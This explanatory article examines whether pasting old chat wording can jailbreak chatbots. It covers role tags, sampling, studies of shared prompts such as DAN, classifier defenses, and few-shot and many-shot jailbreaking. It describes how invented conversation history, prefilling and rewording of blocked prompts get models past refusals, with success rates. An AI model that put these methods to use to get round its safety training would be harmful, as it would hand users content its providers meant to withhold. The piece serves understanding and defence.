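# Whether users can jailbreak a chatbot by copying the wording of earlier conversations

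## What a chatbot receives when a user pastes old wording

A chatbot such as ChatGPT is built around a large language model, which learns to predict what comes next from a vast amount of text. The companies that run chatbots also train them to refuse certain requests, such as requests for help building a weapon. A *jailbreak* is an input that gets a model to produce content its safety training taught it to refuse. When somebody posts a conversation in which the chatbot complied, other people paste the wording into their own chats or write something similar. Some people instead copy wording because they have seen a screenshot of a striking answer and want to show that the chatbot always gives it. Both groups assume that the wording produced the answer and will produce it again. Whether they are right depends first on what the model receives when a user presses "send", which is much more than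 the words in the message box.

### One stream of tokens

Before a model processes a conversation, software splits the text into *tokens*. OpenAI (2025) defines these in its Model Spec, the public document on how the company wants its models to behave, as small units such as a word or a piece of a word. The model takes in one sequence of tokens and continues it. According to *Chat templates*, a programmers' guide from Hugging Face, a company that hosts openly available models, the main thing to understand about chat models is that they still only continue text, although training for chat changes the kind of text they continue. The model receives the dialogue on the screen as one document, and the software sends the whole document again, a little longer, with every new message.

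Each stretch of text has a *role*, a label that shows the model where the text comes from. The usual roles are system (standing instructions from the provider or the application's builder), user, assistant (the chatbot's replies), reasoning (the working that some models write out before they reply) and tool (web pages, search results and the output of programs). OpenAI uses "system" for its own instructions and "developer" for those of the application's builder. A *role tag* is the marker that the provider's software puts around a stretch of text to show its role. These markers differ between models, even those derived from the same original.

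OpenAI shows the full arrangement in its guide to "harmony", the format for its openly released gpt-oss models. The input begins with a system message that gives the model's identity, the date its training knowledge ends, the current date and how much reasoning the model should do. The developer's instructions follow, then the conversation so far, then the new user message. The input ends with the start of an empty assistant message, which the model then fills in.

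Commercial products add more to the model's input. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) mentions custom instructions and memory, which let a user's stated preferences or notes saved from earlier chats shape a reply. Users can't see most of this added material and normally see only their own messages and the replies. When a conversation grows too long for the model, ChatGPT drops some of it from the input, and the user may not know which parts are missing.

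Suppose that on Monday a user asks for the capital of Australia, the chatbot answers "Canberra", and the user asks how many people live there. The stream now holds the hidden instructions, the first question under a user tag, "Canberra" under an assistant tag, and the second question under another user tag. On Tuesday the same user opens a new chat and pastes in the whole exchange, from the first question to the second. The words and their order are the same, but the software puts a single user tag around all of them, so "Canberra" is now marked as something the user typed instead of the chatbot's reply. Copying a line such as "ChatGPT said" doesn't change the tags, because those words are also part of the user's message. The application sets the roles, and a person at a chat window can't choose them. *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell, 2026) describes an attacker's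 position in the same way, saying that the attacker controls the style while the provider controls the tags.

Pasting old wording into a new message matters when a model is supposed to treat text differently according to its source. OpenAI ranks instructions by authority, starting with fixed rules that nobody can override in a conversation, followed by system, developer and user instructions. The assistant's earlier messages, tool output and quoted text have no authority. Taken literally, this means that an instruction in an old assistant reply has no authority there, but counts as a user instruction if a user pastes it into a message without quotation marks. It still ranks well below the fixed rules, and OpenAI adds that a model should not let lower-ranking text, including its own previous messages, change how it interprets higher-ranking rules. If a model follows these rules, a user gains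 nothing by showing it that it complied before. Real models may not always follow them, in particular because of what Ye and colleagues call *role confusion*, in which a model internally treats text as coming from the role it sounds like instead of the role on its tag.

### Jailbreak and prompt injection

*Prompt injection* is text from a less trusted source that a model obeys as if it came from a more trusted one. In an example from OpenAI's Model Spec, a user pastes in an article on productivity and asks for a summary to send to colleagues. The last line of the article, which the user has evidently not read, tells the assistant to search the user's email for social security numbers and forward them to a stranger. A model that does so treats an instruction in the article as though the user had given it. OpenAI wants the model to provide the summary and ask whether the user meant to include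 that last line. Nobody in this example wanted forbidden content, so it involves no jailbreak. A user can also attempt a jailbreak without injection, for example by putting a forbidden request in a piece of fiction without pretending to be anyone else.

The two overlap when a user gets forbidden content by passing off their own text as something with more authority. Ye and colleagues give the examples of user messages that imitate system instructions and user messages that contain a fake record of the assistant's earlier compliance. Pasting an old exchange in the hope of getting the same result is very close to the second example.

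Security writers disagree about whether jailbreaking is a form of prompt injection. OWASP's *LLM01:2025 Prompt Injection*, part of a widely used list of security risks, says it is. Simon Willison, the programmer who coined "prompt injection", has argued against this for years. Willison (2024) complains of people who write "prompt injection" when they mean jailbreaking, and Willison, in *Adversarial Machine Learning*, faults the US National Institute of Standards and Technology for the same mistake in an earlier edition of its catalogue of attacks. His test, quoted in maxime.sh's *Prompt Injection versus Jailbreaking Definitions*, is that an attack counts as injection only if an application has joined untrusted text to a trusted prompt. The current edition of the catalogue, NIST (2025), comes closer to his view. It defines a jailbreak by its purpose, which is to get round restrictions on output,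 and an injection by its means, which is joining untrusted input to a more trusted party's prompt. One input can easily meet both definitions.

### Refusal, and the part that chance plays

Refusals come mostly from training. In the typical sequence that NIST describes, a developer first trains a model to predict the next token in a huge collection of internet text, which gives it many abilities, including some the developer would rather it did not use. The developer then trains it on examples of ideal replies, asks people to compare alternative replies, trains a second model to predict their preferences, and uses the second model's scores to train the first to give replies that people prefer. *Safety training* is the part of this work that deals with harmful requests. It gives the model a tendency to refuse that depends on the whole input, not on a list of banned sentences, so wording can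 matter. According to NIST, an attacker can use an input that the model can interpret but that is unlike anything in its safety training, or one that sets the aim of safety against another trained aim, such as doing what the user asks. OpenAI acknowledges that no training process can cover every case. Some products also run a separate program that checks messages or replies and can end the exchange, so a refusal on the screen may not come from the model itself.

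Chance comes in at the last step. For each position in its reply the model computes a score for every token it could write next. Software converts the scores into probabilities, draws one token at random according to them, adds it to the stream and starts again. This is *sampling*. *Temperature* is the setting that controls how much chance enters each choice. If *z*ᵢ is the score of token *i* and *T* the temperature, the probability of that token is

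*p*ᵢ = exp(*z*ᵢ / *T*) / Σⱼ exp(*z*ⱼ / *T*),

where the sum runs over all the tokens that could come next. Suppose, to keep the arithmetic small, that a reply can begin in only two ways: with a token that leads into a refusal, which scores 2, or with a token that leads into an answer, which scores 0. At a temperature of 1 the refusal has a probability of 88 percent and the answer 12 percent. Halve the temperature and the refusal rises to 98 percent; double it and the refusal falls to 73. As the temperature approaches zero the higher score wins every time, and in principle the chance disappears.

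A user who sends this imaginary request ten times at a temperature of 1 has a 72 percent chance of getting at least one answer, even though the input is the same each time and the model refuses nearly nine times in ten. Real replies run to hundreds of tokens. The model samples each token, and an early one changes the input for all the later ones, so two replies that first differ at the third word may end up very different. Researchers have measured how much replies differ in practice by repeating prompts. NIST lists temperature among the settings that a provider may make available to users or withhold.

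### Three meanings of "copying"

People who say that they copied an earlier conversation may have done any of three things.

*Verbatim reuse* is pasting a prompt that someone else has used, word for word. Many shared jailbreaks are a fixed text with room for the user's own request. A *universal jailbreak* is a text of this kind meant to work with many different harmful requests. Once a fixed text has circulated, it is the easiest kind of prompt for a provider to recognise.

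*Style imitation* is writing a new request in the style of text that worked before, without copying its words. Someone who used the limerick prompt might keep its cheerful tone, length and layout but ask about plumbing. Users can also imitate the style of system instructions or of a chatbot's reasoning. If style imitation works, it relies on features that many different texts share, so a filter that looks for one known text will miss it.

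*Invented history* means supplying or claiming earlier chatbot turns that never took place in the current conversation. Tuesday's paste of the Canberra exchange counts, even though the exchange was genuine on Monday, because the chatbot said none of it in Tuesday's chat. Invented history entered in a chat window reaches the model tagged as user text. A programmer who uses an API, the interface through which other software calls the model, can often send it under real assistant tags instead. OpenAI, for example, lets developers send "assistant" messages that the model never produced. Hugging Face's guide describes a related technique called "prefilling", in which the programmer writes the first words of a reply and the model continues it. An experiment that uses real assistant tags is therefore weak evidence about what happens when someone pastes a transcript into ChatGPT.

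One paste can combine these. A user who copies a whole old exchange pastes in the original user's prompt, which is verbatim reuse, and the chatbot's answer, which is invented history. If the chatbot then complies, the user cannot tell from the result alone which part was responsible.

### Attempts and requests

Researchers usually report how well a jailbreak works as an *attack success rate*, the share of cases in which a grader (a person or another model) judges that the model complied. The rate depends heavily on whether each case is an attempt, meaning a single message, or a request, meaning one thing the attacker wants. A request counts as a success if any attempt at it succeeds.

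The success rate per attempt can differ greatly from the share of requests that succeed at least once. Suppose a tester tries 100 requests ten times each, and the model complies in 50 of the 1,000 attempts, or 5 percent. If the 50 successes fall on 50 different requests, the rate per request is 50 percent, and an attacker who keeps retrying will get half of what they ask for. If the model instead complies every time with five requests and never with the other 95, the rate per request is also 5 percent, and retrying doesn't help because the outcome depends on the subject of the request.

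It also matters whether the cases are different requests or repetitions of one task. One experiment by Ye and colleagues uses a standard set of 313 harmful requests, so its results cover a range of subjects. Another runs 100 attacks in which a web page tries to make an AI agent upload a private file, so a percentage from it describes a single situation. Success is easy to judge in the file experiment, because the file is either uploaded or not. With a written reply, a grader has to decide whether a willing tone and vague contents amount to compliance, and a lenient grader will report a higher rate than a strict one for the same replies.

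### What a copied prompt leaves behind

Even a perfect copy of the words brings over only one part of what produced the original answer. It leaves behind:

- The model version. Providers keep retraining and replacing the models behind a product, and OpenAI says that it continually updates its own to bring them closer to a Model Spec that itself changes.
- The system instructions. These can differ between an app, a website and a company's customer-service bot, and in the harmony format they include the date. They can also depend on who is asking. OpenAI's *Updating our Model Spec with teen protections* (2025) introduced principles for users aged 13 to 17, so a teenager and an adult who send the same words may get different answers by design.
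- Memory and custom instructions, which belong to the account. Two people with brand-new chats may still not start from the same place.
- The earlier turns. A screenshot often shows the last question and answer of a longer conversation. Pasting that conversation in full restores the words but puts them under the user's tag.
- The random draw. No copy can bring this over, and nobody can read it off a screenshot.

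If a copied prompt fails, that is therefore poor evidence that the original screenshot was fake. Success is also poor evidence that the wording was responsible, since the chatbot might have answered a plain question just as readily. A user at a chat window can test the wording's effect only roughly, by also asking the plain question, turning memory off where the product allows it, and sending each version many times in fresh chats. Researchers using an API can usually choose the model, write the standing instructions and supply the earlier turns, but OpenAI may still insert system messages that a developer never sees.

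## How shared jailbreak prompts spread and how long they work

Verbatim reuse is better documented than the other two kinds of copying because people who find a jailbreak often post it publicly. Users were doing this within weeks of ChatGPT's release in November 2022. Three research groups collected the posted prompts and tested them on 2023 models. Providers have since replaced those models, so the success rates are out of date, but the studies still show how a prompt spreads and what can happen to it after a provider reacts.

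### Where the prompts came from

Shen, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Do Anything Now*, made the largest collection. They gathered 15,140 prompts of every kind from December 2022 to December 2023 from three Reddit forums, six servers (invitation-only groups) on the chat service Discord, three prompt-sharing websites and two public datasets. For most sources, they counted a prompt as a jailbreak if the poster had tagged it as one or posted it in a place devoted to jailbreaks. That left 1,405 jailbreaks from 803 accounts. Most of these accounts belonged to amateurs, and 632 shared a jailbreak only once. Another 28 accounts kept revising and sharing prompts for more than 100 days, and the most active posted 36 prompts over 250 days.

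The posters used the term "jailbreak" loosely. For *JAILBREAKSOVERTIME*, a later study of how to detect jailbreaks, Piet, Chow and colleagues (2025) reviewed 2,674 prompts from the same collection and kept only about 900 as universal jailbreaks. Many of the others were long role-plays written for one purpose, harmful questions with no jailbreak attached, or harmless or borderline prompts.

Shen and colleagues looked for prompts that were versions of one another by measuring the edit distance between every pair, which is the number of single-character changes needed to turn one text into the other. They linked the pairs that were similar enough, which divided the collection into 131 families. About nine in ten families had fewer than nine members, and these appeared on average in two sources, from two accounts, over 42 days. The eleven larger families averaged seven sources, 24 accounts and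 208 days. Each span covers all versions in a family, so a long one can mean that people kept rewriting a text after the original had stopped working.

One of the earliest large families of jailbreak prompts was DAN, short for "do anything now", in which ChatGPT plays a second AI that has no rules. The first example appeared on a Reddit forum on 8 January 2023. Variants reached other forums and Discord about a month later, and the family stopped spreading after October, perhaps because OpenAI kept blocking it. Jailbreaks usually started on Reddit or Discord and appeared on websites an average of 23 days later. One family took 142 days to get from Discord to Reddit, and some Discord users asked others to keep the prompts off public platforms to avoid detection. Websites became the main channel in September 2023 and carried more than three quarters of the jailbreaks posted in the following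 months.

The other two collections are smaller. Liu, Deng and colleagues (2023), in *Jailbreaking ChatGPT via Prompt Engineering*, took 78 prompts from JailbreakChat, a website where people uploaded jailbreaks and voted on whether they worked. The prompts date from 11 February to late April 2023. Yu, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Don't Listen To Me*, collected 448 prompts from JailbreakChat, Reddit, Discord, code-sharing pages and FlowGPT, partly with a program and partly by hand. They removed duplicates but kept different versions of well-known prompts, and their program skipped prompts that users had scored negatively. They focused more on what the prompts did and how people write them than on how long each one circulated.

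### How often pasted prompts worked in 2023

All three groups combined the shared texts with forbidden questions, sent each combination five times, and counted successes per attempt.

| Study | Shared prompts tested | What counted as success | Share of attempts that succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues | 78 from JailbreakChat | A person judged that the reply broke OpenAI's policy | GPT-3.5: 87%; GPT-4: 75% |
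| Shen and colleagues | 55 from the eleven largest families | The reply answered the question | GPT-3.5: 69%; GPT-4: 69% |
| Yu and colleagues | 448 from several sources | A person judged the reply to be anything other than a refusal | 20% to 29%, depending on the type of prompt |

Yu and colleagues used the most generous test but found the lowest rates. Their collection was broader than the other two, and their rates also cover PaLM 2, a Google model. Shen and colleagues drew their 55 prompts only from the families that had spread furthest, and tested them on March 2023 versions of the OpenAI models. The choice of questions also had a large effect, as the tests without any jailbreak show.

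Liu and colleagues wrote 40 questions on eight subjects that OpenAI's policy banned. GPT-4 gave a forbidden answer to the plain questions 29 percent of the time, and 75 percent of the time when a shared jailbreak prompt was added. Two of the subjects, political campaigning and high-risk government decisions, raise both figures because the models answered every question about them with or without a jailbreak. Without those two subjects, the study's counts give 5 percent for plain questions and 66 percent for questions with a jailbreak.

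In the larger test by Shen and colleagues, with 390 questions on 13 subjects, adding a jailbreak sometimes made the model less likely to answer. Jailbreaks raised the share of questions about illegal activity that GPT-3.5 answered from 5 percent to 52 percent, but lowered the share for political lobbying from 97 percent to 90 percent. In one case the model wrote a series of campaign emails when asked directly, but refused when the same request came inside a role-play, because its assigned role had nothing to do with emails.

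Yu and colleagues found that only four of the 448 prompts worked broadly, meaning that they drew something other than a refusal in more than half of all attempts, averaged over every kind of harmful question and all three models, and that their most harmful replies reached a minimum level of detail. In the strongest of the four, changing the names of the fictional characters made little difference, but removing either of two longer elements of the instructions cut the success rate by almost half. Similarly, they observed that many versions of DAN differed only in the name of the imaginary AI and did about equally well. Much of the exact wording that a user copies from such a prompt therefore has little effect.

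### What happened when OpenAI reacted

Shen and colleagues repeated their test on three dated versions of GPT-3.5. The percentages are shares of attempts.

| Version of GPT-3.5 | Plain question | 55 prompts from large families | 129 prompts from small families | Best prompt, large families | Best prompt, small families |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| March 2023 | 41% | 69% | 64% | 100% | 100% |
| June 2023 | 41% | 67% | 61% | 100% | 100% |
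| November 2023 | 42% | 10% | 16% | 48% | 87% |

The shared prompts remained nearly as effective for at least three months. Sometime between the June and November versions, most of them stopped working, and about 71 percent of the 55 well-known prompts now succeeded in fewer than one attempt in ten, including those that had previously worked best. The model still answered plain questions about as often as before, so on the November version a person who pasted a well-known jailbreak was on average about a quarter as likely to get an answer as a person who simply asked.

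Shen and colleagues put a harmless sum, one plus one, into the prompts that had stopped working, and the November version of the model refused that too. A model that had only become more careful about topics like weapons or fraud would have done the sum. The researchers suspect that OpenAI had added an undisclosed safeguard against jailbreak attempts. It seems to have reacted to the shared text rather than the request inside it, although nobody outside OpenAI could confirm how it worked.

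The obscure prompts remained slightly more effective. Three of the 129 from small families, two from Discord and one from FlowGPT, still succeeded in more than 80 percent of attempts in November. The figures fit the plausible explanation that a provider catches widely posted prompts first, but the difference between 10 and 16 percent is too small to prove it.

### How a developer acts on known wording

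A developer who has seen a jailbreak can train the model further to refuse the same text. Piet and colleagues point out that retraining a large model takes a lot of time and money, so its safety training often runs months behind the newest jailbreaks. Retraining a small *classifier*, a program that sorts text into categories, is much cheaper, and the developer can use it to check messages, replies or both.

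A classifier is reliable only on the kinds of text it was trained on, which was a serious limit in 2023. Shen and colleagues added three publicly available safeguards to GPT-3.5. The best, OpenAI's own moderation service, lowered the average success rate of shared jailbreaks by 9 percentage points, while the other two lowered it by 3 and 2. The moderation service lowered the success rate of the single most effective prompt by 43 points. It checked for openly hateful or violent language, so it could miss replies that gave harmful advice in neutral terms. Checking the input is also difficult because most of the jailbreaks closely resembled ordinary prompts for games and stories, which also ask the chatbot to play a character.

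False alarms matter as much as misses. If a service receives a million messages a day and 100 of them contain a jailbreak, a classifier that wrongly flags 1 percent of harmless messages will stop about 10,000 of them every day. At 0.1 percent it will stop about 1,000, which is still ten for every real jailbreak. Piet and colleagues therefore fix the false-alarm rate at a low value and measure how many jailbreaks the classifier misses.

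### JailbreaksOverTime

They mainly wanted to know how quickly a classifier goes out of date. Privacy rules kept them from testing one on a provider's real traffic, so they built a substitute dataset of 3,900 jailbreaks and 19,650 harmless requests, all dated between February and December 2023. The harmless requests come from WildChat, a collection of real chatbot conversations, which they first searched for jailbreaks, finding 54. About 900 of the jailbreaks in the dataset are the universal ones from Shen and colleagues' collection, and the other 3,000 are partly simulated.

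For these the researchers used 188 archived copies of JailbreakChat, which contained 76 suitable jailbreaks and the votes for each. The votes don't reveal how often anyone used a text, so the researchers had to assume a link. They imagined two types of user. Novices pick a jailbreak with a probability proportional to its net votes, the votes for it minus the votes against. Experienced users follow trends and pick in proportion to how fast the net votes are rising. If *v*ᵢ is the net vote for jailbreak *i* on a given day, the two probabilities are

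*p*ᵢ = *v*ᵢ / Σⱼ *v*ⱼ for novices, and *p*ᵢ = *v*ᵢ′ / Σⱼ *v*ⱼ′ for experienced users,

where *v*′ is the rate of change and any negative value counts as zero. Take three jailbreaks with 60, 30 and 10 net votes, which are gaining 0, 5 and 15 votes a day. A novice picks them with probabilities of 60, 30 and 10 percent, an experienced user with probabilities of 0, 25 and 75. The researchers drew ten jailbreaks for each day, giving the two types of user equal weight, and attached a different harmful request to each text that lacked one.

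Piet and colleagues generously describe the result as a collection of real user interactions. People did write the jailbreaks, but three quarters of the frequencies come from the formula. The 3,000 draws also come from only 76 texts, so each text appears about 39 times on average with a new request attached. The collection therefore models verbatim reuse fairly well but is a poor model of imitation.

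The researchers trained a small language model on the first month of data to tell jailbreaks from harmless requests, then did not retrain it for nine months. The share of jailbreaks it missed rose from 0.2 to 5.5 percent over that time, as newly popular jailbreaks looked less and less like the old ones.

Next the researchers retrained the classifier every week on its own labels. Each week's classifier labelled the new messages as jailbreaks or harmless, and the researchers added the labelled messages to the training data to train the next one. No person checked the labels after the first month. Over the whole period, at a false-alarm rate of 0.1 percent, weekly retraining cut the share of missed jailbreaks from about 4 percent to 0.3 percent, and weekly retraining on correct labels did no better.

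A classifier trained on its own labels could easily get worse, because some of those labels are wrong. When the first labelled period lasted only a week, the self-trained classifier missed 2.7 percent of jailbreaks at a looser false-alarm rate of 0.3 percent, while one trained on correct labels missed 0.2 percent. With monthly retraining, the self-trained version missed 4.4 percent. Piet and colleagues say the full method succeeds because universal jailbreaks evolve slowly, so this week's texts are close enough to last week's for the classifier to label them correctly. Their simulation probably contributes to this success, because it draws texts according to votes, which add up over months, so the mix of texts changes gradually. Real traffic might shift overnight after a single popular post.

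The study also left out some harder cases, covering only jailbreaks that people wrote by hand, that fit in one message, and that work with many requests. The researchers assumed that attackers don't know about the classifier and don't rewrite their prompts to get past it. The 0.3 percent figure therefore measures how well a developer can recognise prompts already in circulation that attackers haven't changed to avoid detection.

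### When the wording changes

Many people change the wording, some without knowing that a filter exists. Yu and colleagues asked 92 people to get GPT-3.5 to write a fake news story. Half rated their knowledge of jailbreaks as high, and most of this half imitated known prompts, often borrowing names and stock phrases from them. The paper reports the number as 41, or 95.3 percent, though 41 of the 46 people in this half is 89 percent. The less experienced half mostly began by asking outright, which failed every time, but some later invented their own approaches. Their prompts were more varied than the experts', possibly because they had fewer examples in mind.

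Yu and colleagues then took 766 of the participants' failed attempts and had one language model rewrite them repeatedly while another scored the replies. All but 37 produced a fake news story within 100 rounds. This 95 percent success rate per starting prompt isn't comparable with the per-attempt rates in the earlier table, because it covers a single task and allows many tries for each prompt. It does mean that, for an attacker who could automate the rewriting, a refusal was weak evidence that the next version would also fail.

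Rewording prompts also helped them get past the safeguard of November 2023. Shen and colleagues used several automatic methods to alter the blocked prompts while largely preserving their meaning. The average success rate rose from 10 percent to between 27 and 39 percent, depending on the method, and the best single prompt's rate rose from 48 percent to as much as 86 percent. The average was still below the 69 percent measured in March. On average, it took roughly seven to ten altered versions to do better than before. Since changing a few words can make a blocked prompt work again, the safeguard must depend to some extent on those words. Other experiments rewrite the whole input in a neutral style to test whether style itself makes the difference.

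Piet and colleagues found the same weakness in a defense. They tested their retrained classifier on jailbreaks generated automatically by two programs, AutoDAN and GCG. Its training data included no text from either program. Among the prompts that drew a harmful reply, it caught 10 percent of those from AutoDAN and 14 percent of those from GCG, compared with 99.7 percent of the jailbreaks in the main collection.

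For such cases they built a second detector that tests what a text does. It takes a message that has already drawn a harmful reply and separates the suspected jailbreak from the request. It then attaches the jailbreak to ten other harmful requests, each of a different kind, and sends them to a test model. If the replies show at least five kinds of harm, it treats the text as a universal jailbreak. This detector caught 51 percent of the successful AutoDAN prompts and 79 percent of the GCG ones. On the main collection it did worse than the classifier, missing 4 percent of successful jailbreaks at a false-alarm rate of 1 percent, and it costs more to run. The researchers suggest using the two together, so that analysts can add whatever the second detector finds to the classifier's training data. However, the second detector can notice a new jailbreak only after someone has used it successfully,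 so the first users will usually get their answer.

A recent public case followed the same pattern of patch and alteration. In June 2026 the BBC reported that Mindgard, a British company that tests AI systems for weaknesses, had got ChatGPT to produce sexualised and very violent images. Mindgard had slightly changed a widely shared prompt that people used to make humorous pictures. The altered prompt didn't mention a subject, and the model added the gore itself. The BBC did not publish the wording. MyJoyOnline's *ChatGPT can be made to generate sexualised and violent images, researchers find* reprints the report.

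Mindgard says that it told OpenAI in May and received only an automated reply. Its researchers believe that OpenAI then tried to block the prompt, and say they easily got round the block. After the BBC contacted OpenAI, the company said: "After investigating this trend, we've introduced additional safeguards against this type of prompt." According to Nairametrics' *Researchers discover ChatGPT can be tricked into generating sexualised, violent images* (2026), OpenAI also said that it uses automated systems and human review to find and block harmful material. Mindgard says that further small changes to the prompt still produced disturbing images after OpenAI introduced the new safeguards.

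The BBC saw how Mindgard prompted the model and looked at some of the images, so there is little reason to doubt that the method worked. Its success rate is unknown because neither Mindgard's statements nor the news reports give the number of attempts. A safeguard that stopped 95 percent of attempts would still let a persistent tester collect examples. Mindgard also sells this kind of testing and has an interest in finding faults. The BBC called the model, GPT-5.4, the latest public version, while InternetUA's *ChatGPT генерує жорстокі зображення без прямих вказівок* (2026) called it the second-latest. The case suggests that in 2026 a provider could respond to a known prompt twice and still, by Mindgard's account, leave close variants of it working.

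### What votes, popularity and age reveal

People who look for a jailbreak rarely have test results. They have a score, a crowd of other users and perhaps a date.

A prompt's score on JailbreakChat was its upvotes minus its downvotes. Users could change their votes at any time, but someone whose copy of a prompt stopped working in November had no particular reason to return and report it. Votes from the spring could therefore keep a prompt near the top of the page after it had stopped working. The page listed prompts by score, so those at the top got more visitors and more chances to collect votes. Piet and colleagues treat the score as a sign of cumulative success. It supports little more than that, because it doesn't record which model version a voter used, how many tries it took or what the question was.

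The three studies don't fully establish how well votes predict success. Yu and colleagues excluded prompts with negative scores, so their data lack the prompts users liked least, which would have made the best comparison. Shen and colleagues provide better evidence because they tested both widespread and little-known families of prompts. In March 2023, prompts from large families succeeded in 69 percent of attempts and those from small families in 64 percent. In the large families, 27 percent of prompts succeeded more than 95 percent of the time, compared with 12 percent in the small families. Popularity was therefore fairly useful for finding a strong prompt, but obscurity was only weak evidence that a prompt would fail.

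Continued circulation is even weaker evidence that a prompt works. Versions from several of the large families were still appearing in November and December 2023, when the then-current version of GPT-3.5 was refusing most such prompts. Some posters may have been using other models, and others sharing prompts they hadn't tried. Shen and colleagues note that the comments under shared jailbreaks often turned into discussions of whether the prompts worked at all.

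The effect of a prompt's age is also hard to determine. Liu and colleagues compared four versions of DAN over 200 attempts each. Version 9.0 succeeded every time, 8.6 and 7.0 nearly every time, and 5.0 only 93 times. They concluded that OpenAI had begun to block the older texts. They may be right, but they list the same creation date, 25 February 2023, for versions 5.0, 7.0 and 8.6, so those dates can't explain why 5.0 succeeded about half as often as the other two. Version 5.0 may have been a weaker text from the start. Separating the two explanations would have required running the same text on an earlier model and a later one, as Shen and colleagues did with theirs.

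## Experiments with invented or pasted conversation history

Some users paste in a whole exchange in which a chatbot complied, or tell the chatbot that it has already answered their question. Researchers have experimented with both forms of invented history since 2023, mostly on models that providers have now replaced.

### Why earlier turns affect later ones

A language model continues patterns in its input. If the input lists English words with their French translations and ends with one more English word, the model supplies the French. Researchers call this *in-context learning* because the model learns a task from examples in its input, without further training. A series of exchanges in which an assistant answers harmful questions is also a pattern, and if the input ends with one more harmful question, the model may continue the pattern by answering it.

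Role tags can add to this. Ackerman and Panickssery (2025) explain in *Mitigating Many-Shot Jailbreaking* that a model learns to expect different things under each tag. User text comes from outside, so it may be rude, mistaken or harmful. Assistant text in training is usually the model's own writing and usually follows the rules. The model therefore treats a harmful answer under the assistant tag as its own earlier conduct, and staying consistent means answering the next harmful request too.

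Two invented earlier turns can be enough to get past weak safety training. In *Hidden in Plain Sight*, Wei, Zhao and colleagues (2024) asked several models whether they agreed with stereotypes about different groups of people. Vicuna, an openly available model, agreed 7 percent of the time on average. When the researchers used an API to insert two earlier turns in which Vicuna appeared to agree with statements on the same topic, its rate of agreement rose to 69 percent.

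### Three ways to supply a past

The Vicuna test used *editable history*, in which a programmer sends invented assistant turns through an API under real assistant tags.

A user at a chat window can only paste a transcript into a message. The whole transcript arrives under a user tag, so only its labels and layout identify it as a conversation. The model may treat it as a quoted document or, wrongly, as its own earlier conversation.

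The simplest option is a *bare claim*, such as "you told me this before". It contains no earlier answer, so the model has no example to continue. In a new chat without memory, the model also has no record to check the claim against.

### From one example to twenty

Wei, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Jailbreak and Guard Aligned Language Models with Only Few In-Context Demonstrations*, tested how many invented exchanges it takes to change a model's behaviour. They picked 20 requests from AdvBench, a standard set of about 500 harmful requests, and obtained harmful answers by attacking a weaker model. They then placed between one and 20 of these request-and-answer pairs before a new request. To count successes, they searched the replies for stock refusal phrases and had a second model judge them. A person decided when the two methods disagreed. The table gives the share of AdvBench requests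 that succeeded, averaged over three runs.

| Invented exchanges | Vicuna-7B | Llama-2-7B | GPT-4 (June 2023) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1% | 0% | 0% |
| 1 | 8% | 0% | 0% |
| 5 | 45% | 12% | 1% |
| 10 | 87% | 58% | 46% |
| 15 | 89% | did not fit | 79% |
| 20 | did not fit | did not fit | 81% |

On HarmBench, another set of harmful requests, GPT-4 complied with 11 percent without any examples and 65 percent with 20.

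GPT-4 barely reacted to five examples but complied with nearly half of the requests after ten. The researchers offer a simplified theory that would produce such a jump. Suppose a model has a safe way of replying and a harmful one, and starts with a small probability *λ* of using the harmful one. Each harmful example fits the harmful way better, so it multiplies the odds in its favour by at least *e*^Δ, where Δ measures how easy the two ways are to tell apart. To bring the model within a small distance *ε* of fully harmful behaviour, it is enough to supply

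*k* ≥ (1/Δ) (ln 2 + ln(1/*λ*) + ln(1/*ε*))

examples. If the odds start at 1 to 10,000 and each example triples them, the probability of a harmful reply is about 2 percent after five examples and 86 percent after ten. Safety training that made the starting odds ten times smaller would cost an attacker only about two more examples. The theory assumes that examples shift the balance between the two ways of replying without changing either of them, which is unlikely to be exactly true of a real model.

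Providers can also use examples to defend against jailbreaks. When Wei, Wang and colleagues put two examples of refusals at the start of the conversation, the success rate of an automated attack called PAIR on GPT-4 fell from 20 to 2 percent. The same defence was much weaker against a longer invented history with ten harmful examples, where it reduced the success rate on Vicuna only from 87 to 56 percent.

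### Many-shot jailbreaking

The 2023 experiments stopped at 20 examples partly because models couldn't accept much more text. Within a year, some models could accept hundreds of times as much, and Anil, Durmus and colleagues (2024) tested prompts containing hundreds of invented exchanges in *Many-shot Jailbreaking*. They had a model without safety training write harmful questions and answers, shuffled the pairs, laid them out as a dialogue between a user and an assistant, and added the real request at the end. Most of the tests used Claude 2.0, a 2023 model from Anthropic.

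Five exchanges had no effect on Claude 2.0, but 256 worked consistently. The tests covered requests for violent, deceptive and other forbidden content, harmless questions meant to draw insults from the model, and yes-or-no questions about traits such as psychopathy. On the forbidden requests, the share of harmful replies was still rising when the input reached nearly 70,000 tokens. On the personality questions, about 128 exchanges were enough for all five models compared, including GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. Answering yes or no on a personality test is much less serious than giving usable instructions for a weapon, so the 128 figure is weak evidence of how many exchanges the most dangerous requests would take.

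The effect grew according to a *power law*, a regular curve on which each further example adds less than the one before. If *P* is the probability of a particular harmful reply after *n* examples, the average of −ln *P* follows

−ln *P* = *C n*^(−*α*) + *K*,

where *C* reflects how unlikely the reply is at the start, *α* how fast the model learns from the examples, and *K* a limit that more examples can't overcome. Take invented values of 16 for *C*, 0.5 for *α* and 0 for *K*. The probability is then 0.03 percent after four examples, 2 percent after 16, 14 percent after 64 and 37 percent after 256. A tester who stopped at four would conclude that the method doesn't work, although the model was already on the same curve. Anil and colleagues found similar curves for ordinary tasks such as answering trivia questions. They therefore suspect that the jailbreak relies on general in-context learning,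 which a developer can't remove without making the model less useful. Larger versions of Claude 2.0 also learned faster from the examples than smaller ones.

The subjects of the examples mattered as well as their number. When the final request concerned deception, examples about discrimination alone failed, but a mixture of every subject except deception worked as well as examples about deception. Pasting many exchanges on one subject may therefore not help a request on another succeed.

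The researchers also tested several defences. More of the usual safety training lowered the probability of a harmful reply to a plain request but left *α* roughly unchanged, so an attacker just needed more examples. Training on many-shot attacks of up to ten exchanges had the same limitation against longer attacks. Changing the prompt before it reached the model gave mixed results. In a test with 205 exchanges, adding examples of refusals reduced the success rate for deception requests only from 61 to 54 percent, but adding written warnings before and after the prompt reduced it to 2 percent. The researchers had not yet measured how much the warnings interfered with ordinary use. *Many-shot jailbreaking* (2024), Anthropic's public summary, reports that the company had already added some mitigations to its own products and warned other developers before publication.

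### Length, examples or labels?

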